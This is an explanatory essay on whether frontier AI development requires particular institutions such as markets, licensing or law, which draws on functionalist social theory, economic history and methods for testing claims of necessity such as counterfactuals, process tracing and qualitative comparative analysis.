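# Does frontier AI need particular institutions? Claims that markets, licensing or law are unavoidable

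## What does it mean to say that frontier AI needs a particular institution?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Writers on AI governance often argue that this work cannot go ahead, or cannot go ahead safely, without a particular institution, usually competitive markets, government licensing or enacted law. An institution here is a lasting set of rules and organisations that shapes what people may do and can expect of each other.

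OpenAI (2024) made an argument for markets when it explained why it wanted a new corporate structure. The company, which began in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations, wrote that it had come to need far more capital than donors could supply, and that investors at this scale "need conventional equity", meaning ordinary shares. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues for licensing. It proposes a machine-readable licence for putting AI systems into use, and warns that without one, people will sooner or later put even well-aligned AI to uses "that society cannot survive". *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a book chapter by Koh and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, argues for law on the grounds that markets work well only where many legal rules already exist, and that firms themselves are creations of corporate law.

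All three texts contain a claim of "functional necessity", though none uses that phrase. Each claims that, under certain conditions, a particular outcome cannot be achieved without a particular institution.

### Frontier AI and the three institutions

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program that a computer derives from data by trial and error rather than one a programmer writes. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, gives several reasons why governments find these models hard to handle. The models have no single use that a regulator could supervise. Nobody has a scientific account of why they work or what abilities will appear as they grow. Companies build the most advanced ones under trade secrecy, and academic laboratories cannot afford to do the same, since training alone cost tens of millions of dollars when Hadfield wrote in mid-2025.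 The frontier also moves, so when Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a national registry of models in July 2023, they set the threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, and expected to shift it.

A market is exchange between independent owners at prices they agree on. A frontier developer buys chips, electricity and skilled labour in markets, and sells access to its models in a market too. It may also raise investment capital in a market. For example, OpenAI's for-profit arm raised a little over $100 million in its first round in 2019, and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

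A licensing regime forbids anyone to carry out an activity until a public authority grants them a licence, and it puts duties on licence holders. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, traces licensing to the 1217 revision of Magna Carta, which required a licence to transfer crown lands, and to an English act of 1552, which required one to run an alehouse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress in 2023 for an agency to license the most capable AI efforts. An article on Lawfare, a law and security site, contrasts licensing with liability, which applies only after harm has occurred.

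Registration is milder than licensing because the developer must make a model known to the authorities but does not need their approval first. Hadfield's registry would collect confidential disclosures about a model's size, training data, tests and known risks, but the model would not have to meet any standard. In practice, registration can work much like licensing, because Hadfield would also make commercial buyers check that a model is registered, so suspending a registration could quickly halt the model's use. Under de facto licensing, developers need official approval although no law requires it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, applies the term to the United States, where an executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for sharing models with federal evaluators. The framework is formally voluntary, and according to a Hoover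 Institution paper, the order forbids anyone to read it as authorising mandatory licensing.

Positive law is law that a recognised authority makes, such as statutes, regulations and court rulings. In private ordering, by contrast, the parties make and enforce the rules themselves without relying on state courts. Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* describes how American railways standardised time zones, track gauges and signalling this way, through a body called the General Time Convention. Law can restrict AI developers, but it also provides things they use every day, such as companies, enforceable contracts and property titles. A licensing statute is only one kind of law, so an argument that frontier AI needs law does not establish that it needs licences.

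### The form of the claim

Every argument of this kind fits one sentence:

*Under conditions C, outcome F cannot be reached without institution I.*

The sentence makes I a necessary condition: take it away and F does not happen. It does not make I sufficient. It also covers every other arrangement that might do I's job, including ones nobody has tried, and that makes it a much stronger statement than "I works". A functional substitute is a different arrangement that does the same job, and one of these, under the same conditions, is enough to defeat the claim. (Talcott Parsons and his critics fought over just this point in twentieth-century sociology.)

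OpenAI's history shows how much depends on C. In 2015 its founders thought that progress relied on key ideas from top researchers and that supercomputers mattered less. A non-profit seemed fitting on that assumption, and it raised $137 million in cash, plus computing credits. By 2019 the company had decided that the most advanced AI would keep needing more computing power, and it estimated that artificial general intelligence, a system better than humans at most economically valuable work, would take on the order of $10 billion to build. By the end of 2024 it was pointing to the hundreds of billions that major companies were investing. The mission stayed roughly the same, but a developmental assumption, a premise about how AI will progress (here, how much it will cost), changed, and the institution that OpenAI said it needed changed with it. The 2024 post also assumes, without saying so,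 that the money must come from private investors. If a government paid for the same chips, OpenAI would not need ordinary shares.

F causes more confusion, because writers shift between building frontier models at all, building them safely, and keeping up with rivals. *AI Deployment Authorisation* says that AI has so far lacked the kind of licence it proposes. Developers built frontier models anyway, so the licence is not necessary for building them. That does not refute the paper's warning, which is about whether society survives the models' use. OpenAI's claim about equity concerns what it will take "for OpenAI to continue pursuing the mission". This is about one company's ability to keep up with rivals, and it could be true even if somebody else built frontier AI under quite different arrangements.

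An institution that serves one of these outcomes may damage another. According to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wants AI systems to pass a safety check before launch, as aircraft do, and accepts that this may take more than a year. Someone whose F is safety can accept that delay, but for someone whose F is staying ahead of rivals, it may mean failure. The Hoover Institution paper reports that President Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft of the June 2026 order because, he said, he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

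Sometimes the definition of the outcome already includes the institution. Hadfield and Freedman write that only the government can set mandatory baselines that apply universally. If "mandatory" means "backed by public authority", this is close to true by definition, and it gives little evidence about whether models would be less safe without such baselines. Their argument about insurance avoids this problem. They argue that insurers cannot price AI risk without clear liability standards, and that those standards require government action. Here the outcome F is an insurer quoting a price, which outsiders can observe, so they can check whether insurers do this where the law is unclear.

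Claims of necessity can also be chained together. Hadfield and Koh's claim about legal rules is a claim about markets. It applies to frontier AI only when combined with a second claim, that frontier AI needs markets, and both must hold under the same conditions and for the same kind of market. If a state laboratory built a frontier model with conscripted engineers and requisitioned chips, that would show that frontier AI doesn't need markets, but it wouldn't refute the claim about markets and law.

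### Broad and narrow descriptions

The strength of the claim depends mostly on how specifically one describes the institution I. Hardly anyone will deny that frontier AI needs "some rules", since any large group of people building something together has some. That claim is almost uninformative because it rules out almost nothing. The claim that frontier AI needs "a federal licensing agency" is much stronger, because it means that regulation by individual states, private certification under contract, and liability law on its own would all be inadequate. If any of these worked even once under the stated conditions, the claim would be false. A licensing agency is a set of rules, so if the agency is necessary, some rules are necessary, but the need for some rules doesn't imply the need for a licensing agency.

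A single document can contain several levels of description. The broadest claim in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal policy, is that "strong institutions are necessary, but they are not sufficient". Courts, standards bodies and safety institutes would all qualify as such institutions, and it is hard to imagine evidence against the claim.

Elsewhere the blueprint makes a more definite claim, that for AGI to benefit everyone the world needs "harmonized legal frameworks and durable institutions", not just voluntary commitments and individual company policies. This claim is testable, because a country that kept frontier AI safe through contracts, insurance and company policies would be evidence against it, as would differing national laws that worked well without harmonisation.

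The narrowest way to describe an institution is to give a detailed design, as OpenAI does. Under its proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates models, would test the most capable ones before public release. CAISI could recommend precautions but could not approve or block a release. If it missed its statutory deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. OpenAI does not call this design necessary. It offers its recommendations as guiding principles and expects others to refine the details. A claim of necessity would also be hard to defend, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a rival design in the same month. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside testing had found too dangerous. If each design would keep frontier AI safe enough on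 its own, neither is necessary.

Moving between levels without noticing can lead to mistakes. A reader who agrees that strong institutions are necessary has not agreed to anything about CAISI, although a document that opens with the general claim and closes with CAISI can make it seem that they have. The reverse mistake is to conclude that no institution is needed because one agency is dispensable.

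Breaking a proposal into parts helps too. Wheeler divides Altman's proposed agency into a licence, a set of standards and a dedicated regulator. He rejects the licence because it would protect incumbents and freely available open models would escape it. He keeps the other two and writes that oversight "requires a new federal agency", which is another narrow claim. His case for standards is stronger than his case for a *new* agency, since strengthening an existing body, as OpenAI proposes for CAISI, might do at least part of the job.

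### What necessity is not

Many statements in this debate sound like claims of necessity but are weaker. Amodei writes that "we should model AI regulation on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration", the body that oversees aircraft safety in the United States. This is a recommendation. A claim of necessity would be that nobody can release frontier AI safely unless an agency of this type has approved it, and Amodei does not write that. He would let either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects do the testing, so he is not claiming that a government agency must do it. In both versions the government can block a release, but he writes only that it "should" have this power.

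An institution can be the cheapest option without being necessary. Hadfield sees a reasonable chance that AI agents, systems that plan and act on general instructions, will have to be able to sue and be sued in their own name. Much of the reasoning is about cost. Tracing every transaction back to the people behind it is expensive, and the law came to treat corporations as persons for comparable reasons. This supports the view that legal personhood would save money, but not that markets would fail without it. Hadfield also describes an alternative in which the law ties each agent to an accountable person or business. The cheapest option comes closer to being necessary when F is keeping up with rivals, because a competitor whose costs are too high eventually drops out.

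An institution may also be likely without being necessary. When Trump signed the June 2026 order, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that its voluntary testing programme was really involuntary licensing. Later that month, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball reported that events had confirmed this, as the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model and OpenAI was apparently limiting GPT 5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. Ball predicted well what officials would do, but that doesn't establish whether safety required them to do it.

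Existing institutions have an advantage in these arguments because everyone can see them working. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls courts, contract law and registers of companies, land and vehicles the "present form" of legal infrastructure, which leaves room for other forms later. Hadfield likewise writes that private companies are still building most of the most advanced technology and that this may change. The companies' success doesn't prove that nobody else could build frontier AI.

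### What depends on the answer

If an institution is unavoidable, all that remains to discuss is its design, including who runs it, what it costs and how far its powers reach. Otherwise, its supporters have to show that it does better than the alternatives. OpenAI's 2024 post goes straight from the need for capital to the merits of a Delaware public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its shareholders' interests against other people's. The post doesn't mention public funding or a smaller ambition.

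*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) describes a similar effect in two 2024 essays by Altman and Amodei. On Barkett's reading, both essays treat the arrival of AGI as historically inevitable and their writers' companies as indispensable to its going well. Barkett writes that futures with other institutions or another pace "are not argued against. They simply do not appear." Two essays are a small sample, and a close reading cannot show whether they persuaded anyone. But readers can easily check for the same omission in any text that calls an institution necessary, by seeing whether it mentions alternatives and gives reasons for dismissing them.

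It is also harmful to deny that an institution is necessary when it is. If Hadfield and Freedman are right about insurance, a government that spends years comparing private alternatives to liability law will have no working market in AI insurance during those years.

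## How have earlier claims that institutions are necessary fared?

Claims about what frontier AI needs are only a few years old, but sociologists and economic historians have made similar claims about modern society as a whole. Some of those are more than sixty years old, so they can be checked against what has happened since. One of the boldest came from Talcott Parsons, a Harvard sociologist who studied societies as systems in which each part does a job for the whole. In *Evolutionary Universals in Society* (1964), he argued that a few institutions are so useful that a society cannot develop beyond a certain point without them.

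### Parsons's evolutionary universals

Parsons defined an "evolutionary universal" as a set of structures that raises adaptive capacity so much that "only systems that develop the complex" can reach certain higher levels of it. Adaptive capacity is the ability to cope with an environment, by changing it as well as adjusting to it. The word "only" makes this a functional necessity claim, in which the outcome F is a high level of adaptive capacity. A society's survival without the institution therefore does not count against the claim, since such a society may survive in a niche, as bacteria do alongside humans.

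Parsons took vision as his model. Eyes evolved separately in molluscs, insects and vertebrates, and he concluded that the higher animals could not have evolved without sight. He wrote that only a few groups, such as bats, had lost it, and that nothing important had evolved from them since. He was wrong about bats, which can see, but many of them hunt by echolocation, using it for much of what other hunters use sight for. The analogy also supports a less specific conclusion than he wanted. Fly and human eyes have quite different anatomies, so even if complex animals need sight, they don't need any particular kind of eye.

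Parsons thought four universals were together fundamental to modern society: bureaucracy, money and markets, a universalistic legal system, and democratic association. His arguments for some are much stronger than for others.

Parsons followed the German sociologist Max Weber, who considered bureaucracy the most effective form of large-scale administration yet invented. Armies, tax offices and large firms do better with it than without it, and Parsons added that "there is no direct substitute for it". But this compares bureaucracy only with the alternatives people had tried by 1964, so it cannot rule out one that nobody had thought of.

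Parsons himself named two substitutes for markets. A government can requisition the labour and goods it needs, or leaders can appeal to people's loyalty to a religion, caste or locality. He objected that requisitioning depends on threats and that loyalties conflict, since a man whose ethnic group asks for his help may ask who will look after his family. Buying goods with money avoids both problems. He was arguing that markets mobilise resources with less friction, and he concluded, with suitable caution, that societies that restrict markets too drastically are "likely to suffer from severe adaptive disadvantages in the long run".

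A universalistic legal system applies general rules to the whole of society and is fairly independent of religious authorities and the government. Parsons admitted that the Mesopotamian, Chinese and Roman empires had developed bureaucracy and markets extensively before any society had fully established such a system, though he thought they had stagnated or become unstable as a result. He then made a narrower claim, that the English type of legal system was "a fundamental prerequisite of the first occurrence of the Industrial Revolution". He explained in a footnote that a social innovation can spread to places that lack some of the conditions it needed to first appear. Because his claim covers only the first occurrence, a country that industrialised later under different law is no evidence against it. But only one country industrialised first, so there is no second case to compare with England.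 Claims about frontier AI face the same difficulty, because the first laboratory to build a new kind of model may need things that its imitators can do without.

A democratic association has elected leaders and members with full voting rights. Parsons argued that large, complex societies need effective government and that a government's power rests mostly on consent. He thought no institution basically different from democratic association could produce consent to particular leaders and decisions. The communist states of the time were an obvious challenge to this argument, and he responded with a prediction.

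### The Soviet Union and China since 1964

Parsons predicted that communist rule would prove unstable. He thought communist states would either move towards elections and several parties, or "regress" into less effective forms of organisation and fall behind. Communist parties everywhere stressed their role in educating people for the new society, and he argued that a party would lose its legitimacy if it kept refusing to trust the people it had educated.

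The Soviet Union fits the prediction quite well. It held contested elections in 1989, the Communist Party gave up its constitutional monopoly on power in 1990, and the state dissolved at the end of 1991. But the Soviet economy was failing and several republics wanted independence, so it is hard to say how much the lack of democracy contributed to the collapse. Russia also did not settle into competitive party politics afterwards.

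China fits Parsons's argument badly. Its Communist Party still rules alone, 62 years after the article appeared, and the economy grew by nearly 10% a year for some three decades after reforms began in 1978, which few people would call regression. But the same reforms support what Parsons wrote about markets. In another footnote, he had suggested that restrictions on markets contributed to the difficulties of the Great Leap Forward, the campaign for rapid industrialisation that began in 1958. After 1978, the leadership allowed farmers and firms to sell much of their output at market prices. Legal rights remained weak as the economy grew. China therefore adopted one of the four universals, markets, but did without another, law, for far longer than the article would lead a reader to expect.

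A defender could answer that the "long run" is not over yet. But Parsons gave no date, and his two branches cover so much that almost any future trouble in China would fit one of them. This makes the prediction nearly impossible to test. Parsons himself wrote only that communist organisation would "probably" fall short, and he asked readers to treat his historical judgements mainly as illustrations of a general idea.

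### Functional substitutes

Robert Merton, who had studied under Parsons, published the main objection to such claims in the 1940s, chiefly in response to anthropologists. In *Robert K. Merton in His Own Words*, he distinguishes the claim that a society needs certain functions from the claim that it needs the institutions that now perform them. He accepted that some functions may be indispensable, but argued that the same function may "be diversely fulfilled by alternative items". Elwell, in *Merton on Structural Functionalism*, gives the example of marriage. Americans choose partners for romantic love, while in other societies parents choose, or families treat marriage as an economic alliance.

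Merton's best-known example was the American political machine, a city party organisation run by a boss. The US Constitution spreads power thinly, so often no official had enough authority to do what groups of citizens wanted. The boss brought the scattered power together, and the machine's local workers helped voters with personal problems. People rightly condemned the machine as corrupt, but it did a job that the official institutions did poorly. A functional substitute can be ugly or even illegal, and de facto licensing of AI is a milder example.

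*Robert K. Merton in His Own Words* also warns about the word "need". An institution may serve some groups in a society and harm others, so anyone who calls it functional has to specify for whom. For instance, an AI developer's need for capital is not necessarily the public's need.

The philosopher Carl Hempel found the logical gap behind all this. Hempel (1905–1997) was the main proponent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*, of the "covering law" theory, on which explaining an event means deriving it from general laws. In 1959 he asked whether anyone could derive the presence of an item from its function. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, quotes the argument that Hempel examined, which runs as follows in slightly simpler words:

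1. At a certain time, system *s* works adequately in a setting of kind *c*.
2. *s* works adequately in that setting only if condition *n* is met.
3. If item *i* were present in *s*, condition *n* would be met.
4. Therefore, item *i* is present in *s*. **(Invalid)**

Steps 1 and 2 imply that something meets the need *n*. But step 3 makes *i* only sufficient for *n*, and some other item might be sufficient too, so *n* and *i → n* together do not imply *i*.

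Hempel used the heart as his example. A healthy vertebrate needs its blood to circulate, and a beating heart would circulate it, but an artificial pump can do the same. As Cummins puts it, "one cannot deduce hearts from circulation". One can deduce only that there is a circulator of some kind.

Changing step 3 to "*n* would be met *only if* *i* were present" makes the argument valid. Hempel rejected this repair because the new premise is usually false, as it is for hearts. In an argument about institutions, that premise is also the point in dispute. OpenAI's case for ordinary shares has the same gap, because needing a lot of capital is not evidence that only shareholders could provide it.

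Cummins considers defending the stronger premise by narrowing the conditions, which works for hearts but not for kidneys. In a vertebrate that no surgeon has altered, at the present stage of evolution, circulation does require a heart. But a person's left kidney has the function of removing waste from the blood, and under normal conditions the right kidney could manage without it. An institution can likewise do a real job and still be dispensable because others overlap with it. A safety regulator, a court that awards damages and an insurer that inspects its customers might each prevent some of the same accidents.

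### How late industrialisers replaced the prerequisites

Hempel's point leaves open whether substitutes exist in practice. Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard, studied industrialisation in Russia, Germany, France, Italy, Austria and Bulgaria and found that they often did. Many scholars of his time believed that every country had to satisfy the same preconditions before it could industrialise. Gerschenkron rejected Karl Marx's account, which emphasised an "original accumulation" of capital in private hands, and the economist Walt Rostow's, which described a series of stages through which all economies pass. Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, describes Gerschenkron's central idea as systematic "substitution for supposed prerequisites".

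Capital is the clearest case of different institutions meeting the same need. England industrialised first, and its manufacturers could rely on private fortunes and reinvested profits. Germany started later, when modern industry required large plants, and had too little private capital to build them, so big banks supplied the money. In Russia, which was further behind still, the state drove the industrial surge of the 1890s, largely by building railways. Banks took over part of its role only in the years before the First World War.

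Gerschenkron hypothesized from this regular pattern that the more backward a country was, the more intervention it needed to direct capital and entrepreneurs into new industries, and the more coercion it used to hold down consumption so that the nation would save. He also expected more backward countries to build larger plants and depend more on borrowed technology. The Russian substitute was expensive, and the peasants bore most of the cost. That is a serious objection to the policy, but it does not show that industry needed private fortunes.

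Gerschenkron also explained that latecomers had options England had lacked, because they could import machines, skilled workers and capital from countries that had already industrialised. The first industrial revolution therefore changed the conditions for all the later ones. This agrees with Parsons's footnote about first occurrence. Both writers would expect a list of prerequisites based on the pioneer's experience to include some that its followers did not need.

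Fishlow writes that even European history does not fit Gerschenkron's model in every detail, and that Gerschenkron paid too little attention to the classes and interests competing to control the state. Historians still argue about whether banks led industrial growth or just followed demand. Gerschenkron did treat Austria as a failure, but Fishlow notes that failed cases were not central to the theory. Studying mainly countries that industrialised shows that each had some source of capital, but shows little about how often countries looked for a substitute for private fortunes and failed to find one. Germany and Russia are enough to refute the claim that industrialisation requires private fortunes. They do not show that a substitute can always be found, or that a country can industrialise without *some* way of gathering capital on a large scale.

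### Why a useful institution survives

In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster attacked a different step in these arguments. He criticised Marxists who explained institutions by their benefits to the ruling class. Elster held that a benefit can explain an institution only if it helps keep the institution going, and that anyone offering such an explanation should be able to describe how. Natural selection provides this link in biology, since animals with a helpful trait leave more offspring, which inherit the trait, but societies often have no such process.

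Deliberate design is one mechanism by which an institution's function can explain why it exists. Cummins illustrates this with a sundial. The pointer casts a shadow that tells the time, and this explains why the pointer is there if somebody put it there for that purpose. But if the pointer is a stone that fell from a ruined building, and local people later started telling the time by it, it has the same function, but the function no longer explains why it is there. Competition is another possible mechanism. A firm with a good working practice may grow, and its rivals may copy the practice, without anyone understanding why it works. Rivalry between states may have a similar effect.

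Elster also objected that some Marxists could make any policy fit their theory by appealing to the long run. When a government did something that hurt capitalists, they could always say it would help capitalists eventually. But if an institution survives only through its effects, bad effects now should weaken it before any later benefits arrive. Only someone with intentions can accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow. Parsons's prediction about communism is open to much the same objection because it had no date.

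The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended functional explanation in Marxism, thought Elster asked for too much. He argued that someone may have good evidence that a thing exists because of its benefits before knowing the mechanism, as naturalists did with animal organs before Darwin. This seems right in principle, but the naturalists had thousands of species to compare. Researchers studying frontier AI have only a handful of developers and a few years of history, so they can hardly do without a mechanism.

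Even a known mechanism would not show that an institution is necessary. *Functional explanation and the problem of functional equivalence* argues that Hempel's problem also affects accounts that explain a biological trait by its history. Past selection may explain why an animal has something that does a certain job without explaining why it has this trait rather than another that would have done the job equally well. An institution's survival is thus weak evidence that nothing else would have worked. And if society cannot survive advanced AI without deployment licences, that is no reason to expect the licences to appear, because societies can fail to get what they need.

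### False necessity and the cost of change

The Brazilian legal philosopher Roberto Mangabeira Unger has made the broadest attack on claims that particular institutions are necessary. In *Overthrowing the Dictatorship of No Alternatives*, he accuses Marx and classical European social theory of "false necessity", the assumption that history offers a closed list of regimes, that each regime is an indivisible system, and that historical laws determine the order of regimes. Unger believes that real structural change is almost always piecemeal, whereas politics could only replace an indivisible regime whole or manage it as it stands.

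Unger applies this to property. Nineteenth-century law tended to give one owner every power over an asset, but he points out that the world's major legal traditions have normally divided those powers among several holders. Even if an economy needs markets, then, it doesn't follow that it needs a particular kind of market or particular property rights. Unger imagines a distant future in which social funds, controlled neither by the government nor by private investors, would auction the temporary use of productive assets to whoever offered the highest return. Anyone claiming that frontier AI needs shareholders would have to rule out arrangements like this one.

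But nobody has run an economy this way, and Unger calls the idea speculative. An untried proposal can expose a gap in an argument for necessity, but it cannot show that the proposed institution would work. China offers stronger support for his view that change can be piecemeal. In the 1980s its state-owned firms delivered a planned quota at official prices and sold the rest at market prices. Planning and markets coexisted this way for years, which should have been impossible if each belonged to an indivisible system.

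The best reply to Unger is that institutions could have been different but may now be hard to change. Economists call this path dependence: early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt, because people have bought equipment, learned skills and made plans to suit the original choice. American railways are an example. After the Civil War, most lines in the South had their rails five feet apart, about three inches wider than was usual in the North. Trains can run on either width, so the wide gauge was never necessary. But a southern company that switched alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours, and the difference lasted for decades. In 1886, after months of preparation, the southern companies together moved one rail inwards along more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days.

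Institutions can also depend on each other. The political economists Peter Hall and David Soskice call this institutional complementarity, and in 2001 they illustrated it with German manufacturing. German banks did not insist on quick profits, so firms could keep their workers through a downturn, and workers who expected to stay had good reason to learn skills that were useful only to their employer. A reformer who replaced the banks with shareholders who wanted quick profits could damage the training of workers without changing any training rules. Merton had made the general point decades earlier. *Robert K. Merton in His Own Words* records that he called it utopian to assume that part of a social system can be removed without affecting the rest, and that he argued this interdependence limits which substitutes will work. His position is much weaker than the one Unger attacks, since it implies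 that some changes are difficult but not that the whole system is indivisible.

Path dependence and complementarity make institutions hard to change but not impossible, and given enough time people may decide to change them anyway. A claim that an institution is necessary should therefore include a time period among its conditions C. Some country might eventually be able to keep frontier AI safe without a certain institution, even if no country with today's companies, capital markets and courts could replace it within five years. The faster AI develops, the more the shorter period matters, because there is less time to build an alternative.

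Claims that change would be too disruptive also need evidence, particularly when the people making them benefit from the present arrangement. OpenAI moved from donations to outside investors in about four years, so a single company can change its institutional form fairly quickly. Replacing a country's courts or capital markets would disrupt the plans of far more people.

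## How can a claim of necessity be tested?

A claim that an institution is necessary has the form *under conditions C, outcome F cannot be reached without institution I*. Nobody can try every arrangement that might disprove such a claim, but researchers can look for a counterexample and work out how much it means if they don't find one. Political scientists, economic historians and medical statisticians have developed methods for both, which apply to any claim of this form.

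### Looking for a counterexample

The simplest test is to look for a case where the outcome occurred without the supposedly necessary condition. *Analysis of necessity*, a textbook chapter on comparing cases, takes an example from the sociologist Theda Skocpol's work on revolutions. One social revolution in a country with a working state would refute the claim that state breakdown is necessary for social revolution, but a breakdown without a revolution would not.

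To test whether frontier AI needs an institution, one can list every developer that reached the frontier and check whether each had the institution, or list every developer that lacked it and check whether any reached the frontier. Seawright (2002), in *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation*, argued that every case in a carefully defined population is useful, whereas some methodologists had recommended studying only certain kinds of case, such as those where the outcome occurred. Seawright reanalysed two well-known studies and found that sampling all cases gave more confidence in the hypothesis than sampling only those with the outcome. The list of successful frontier developers is short and easy to check. A list of organisations that tried without the institution is harder to compile, but it shows how often the claim could have failed.

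A counterexample has to meet C, reach F and lack I, and people will argue about whether it does each of these. Suppose a state laboratory announces a model as good as the best private one. Someone who believes that only private firms can build frontier AI might reply that the laboratory bought its chips from a firm, or copied methods that firms had published. That reply is fair if the original claim was that frontier AI needs private firms somewhere in its supply chain, but irrelevant if the claim was that a private firm must build the model. The best way to prevent this confusion is to write down C, F and I before looking at any cases.

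Social scientists often tolerate a few exceptions to a claim of necessity. *Analysis of necessity* suggests that one exception among a hundred confirming cases might still leave overwhelming evidence that a condition is necessary. A forecaster could reasonably rely on such a pattern, but one genuine exception refutes the claim that F *cannot* be reached without I.

### Looking for substitutes

Hempel's point about hearts and pumps suggests a more active search for substitutes. Researchers can list the institution's jobs, ask who else could do each one, and check whether the substitutes would work together under the same conditions and in the time available. For example, a court could order a developer to stop a release, as a licensing agency can, but perhaps not quickly enough.

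The best-known search of this kind concerns American railroads. Historians had long thought them indispensable to the country's growth in the nineteenth century, and the economic historian Robert Fogel tested this "Axiom of Indispensability" in a 1964 book. The obvious substitute was water transport. According to Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?*, Fogel simulated the canals that Americans would have dug without railroads.

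Fogel compared what shipping would have cost with and without railroads, according to Lance Davis, an economic historian who reviewed the book decades later. For long-distance trade, Fogel looked at wheat, corn, beef and pork on a sample of 30 of the 825 possible routes from Midwestern markets to the East and South. After he added the costs of lost cargoes, slower journeys and canals that froze in winter, the difference came to 0.6% of gross national product. For shorter hauls within regions, one of his measures gave a loss of 2.8%, which fell to 1.2% once he allowed for new canals and better roads. Altogether, without railroads, Americans would have reached their 1 January 1890 income per head by 31 March of the same year.

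Fogel also chose assumptions that made his conclusion harder to reach. He assumed that farmers and their customers would have stayed where they were, and that water transport rates would not have fallen as canals grew busier. This is good practice, since a substitute that does well under unfavourable assumptions would probably have done better in reality. Davis reports one minor flaw. Fogel never solved the mathematical problem that was supposed to pick the cheapest routes, and instead assumed what the solution would be.

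Fogel estimated the cost of doing without railroads, so whether his answer refutes the axiom that they were indispensable depends on F, the outcome they were supposedly necessary for. On his figures, railroads weren't necessary for rapid growth during the nineteenth century, but they were necessary for reaching the exact income of January 1890 by that month. Someone who says that an AI developer must raise private capital "to keep up" should therefore say how far behind counts as failing to keep up.

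### Imagining one case without the institution

Fogel's method was an explicit counterfactual, an account of what would have happened if something had been different. Statisticians have a measure for the same idea, the "probability of necessity". *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) defines it, following Tian and Pearl, for a cause X and an outcome Y that are each either true or false:

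*PN = P(Y would be false if X were false | X is true and Y is true)*

The probability of necessity (PN) is the share of cases with both the institution and the outcome in which the outcome would not have occurred without the institution. In a hypothetical example, ten countries license frontier AI and none has a serious accident. If two of them would have had an accident without licensing, PN is 0.2, and licensing was not necessary for safety in the other eight.

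If a claim of necessity is true, the probability of necessity (PN) is 1 under the stated conditions, so a lower value refutes the claim. But a PN of 1 in past cases doesn't prove the claim, because those countries may all have lacked a substitute that another country could build. PN is also hard to estimate. Nobody can observe the same country with and without a licensing law at the same time, and governments rarely assign such laws at random, as an experiment would require.

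The result depends heavily on what one imagines in the institution's place. If every American railroad had stopped running one morning in 1890, cities would have run short of food within weeks. Fogel asked what would have happened if nobody had ever invented railroads, which would have left people decades to dig canals. His question tests whether a country ever needed the institution, rather than whether it can do without it at short notice. People debating AI regulation can easily confuse these questions, since closing an agency overnight could be dangerous even if another arrangement would have worked from the start.

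### Tracing the steps in between

A counterfactual is more convincing when we can show the steps by which the institution produced the outcome. Political scientists call the search for such evidence process tracing. *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (Mahoney, 2012) describes two main tests. In a hoop test, a hypothesis must fit a particular piece of evidence, so failing eliminates it but passing does not confirm it. In a smoking-gun test, finding the evidence confirms the hypothesis, but not finding it doesn't eliminate the hypothesis. Evidence that only makes a hypothesis more or less likely is called a "straw in the wind".

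To test whether I was necessary for F, an investigator looks for an intermediate step M:

- **Hoop test:** find a step M that was enough to bring about F. If I was necessary for F, it must have been necessary for M too. If M would have happened without I, the claim is false.
- **Smoking-gun test:** find a step M that F could not have happened without. If I was necessary for M, it was necessary for F.

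Mahoney applies the hoop test to Skocpol's claim that close-knit villages were necessary for the peasant revolution in France. Revolts against landlords in 1789 were enough to make that revolution, and historians found that village assemblies had made the revolts possible, so the claim passes. His example of a smoking gun is the Indian state of Kerala, where women have had unusually high status. He reads the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen as holding that this status required widespread female education, which required an active public policy. But in the passage he quotes, they write only that it would be surprising if education had not *contributed* to women's prospects. The test needs evidence that education was necessary, not just that it helped. People easily confuse the two, and doing so at one step weakens the whole chain of evidence.

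Suppose an AI developer discovers before release that its model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, and fixes the fault, which is enough to prevent any harm. The country has a licensing agency, and somebody claims the licence was necessary for this safe release. If internal messages show that engineers had already scheduled the fix when the agency first asked about it, the claim fails the hoop test. If managers intended to release the model without the fix until the agency refused permission, the claim passes. Passing doesn't prove the licence was necessary, however, because an insurer might also have refused.

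Process tracing suits a subject with few cases, because a single well-documented decision can refute a claim. But it depends on good records, and AI companies keep most of theirs private.

### Qualitative comparative analysis

With more cases, researchers can use qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) to find which conditions, or combinations of conditions, go together with an outcome. They give each case a score *x* for the condition and *y* for the outcome, either 0 or 1 in the simplest version. In the "fuzzy" version, scores can fall in between, so a company half-owned by a government might score 0.5 as a private firm.

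The basic measure is the consistency of necessity:

*consistency = Σ min(x, y) / Σ y*

With scores of 0 and 1, this is the share of successful cases that had the condition, and it equals 1 when there are no exceptions. The weakness of consistency is that almost anything common will score well. Every frontier developer has employees who drink coffee, for instance. QCA therefore has a second measure, the relevance of necessity:

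*relevance = Σ (1 − x) / Σ (1 − min(x, y))*

When all scores are 0 or 1, the numerator counts the cases that lack the condition, and the denominator counts the cases that lack the condition, the outcome or both. Relevance is close to 0 when nearly every case has the condition, because hardly any case could then have been an exception to the claim of necessity.

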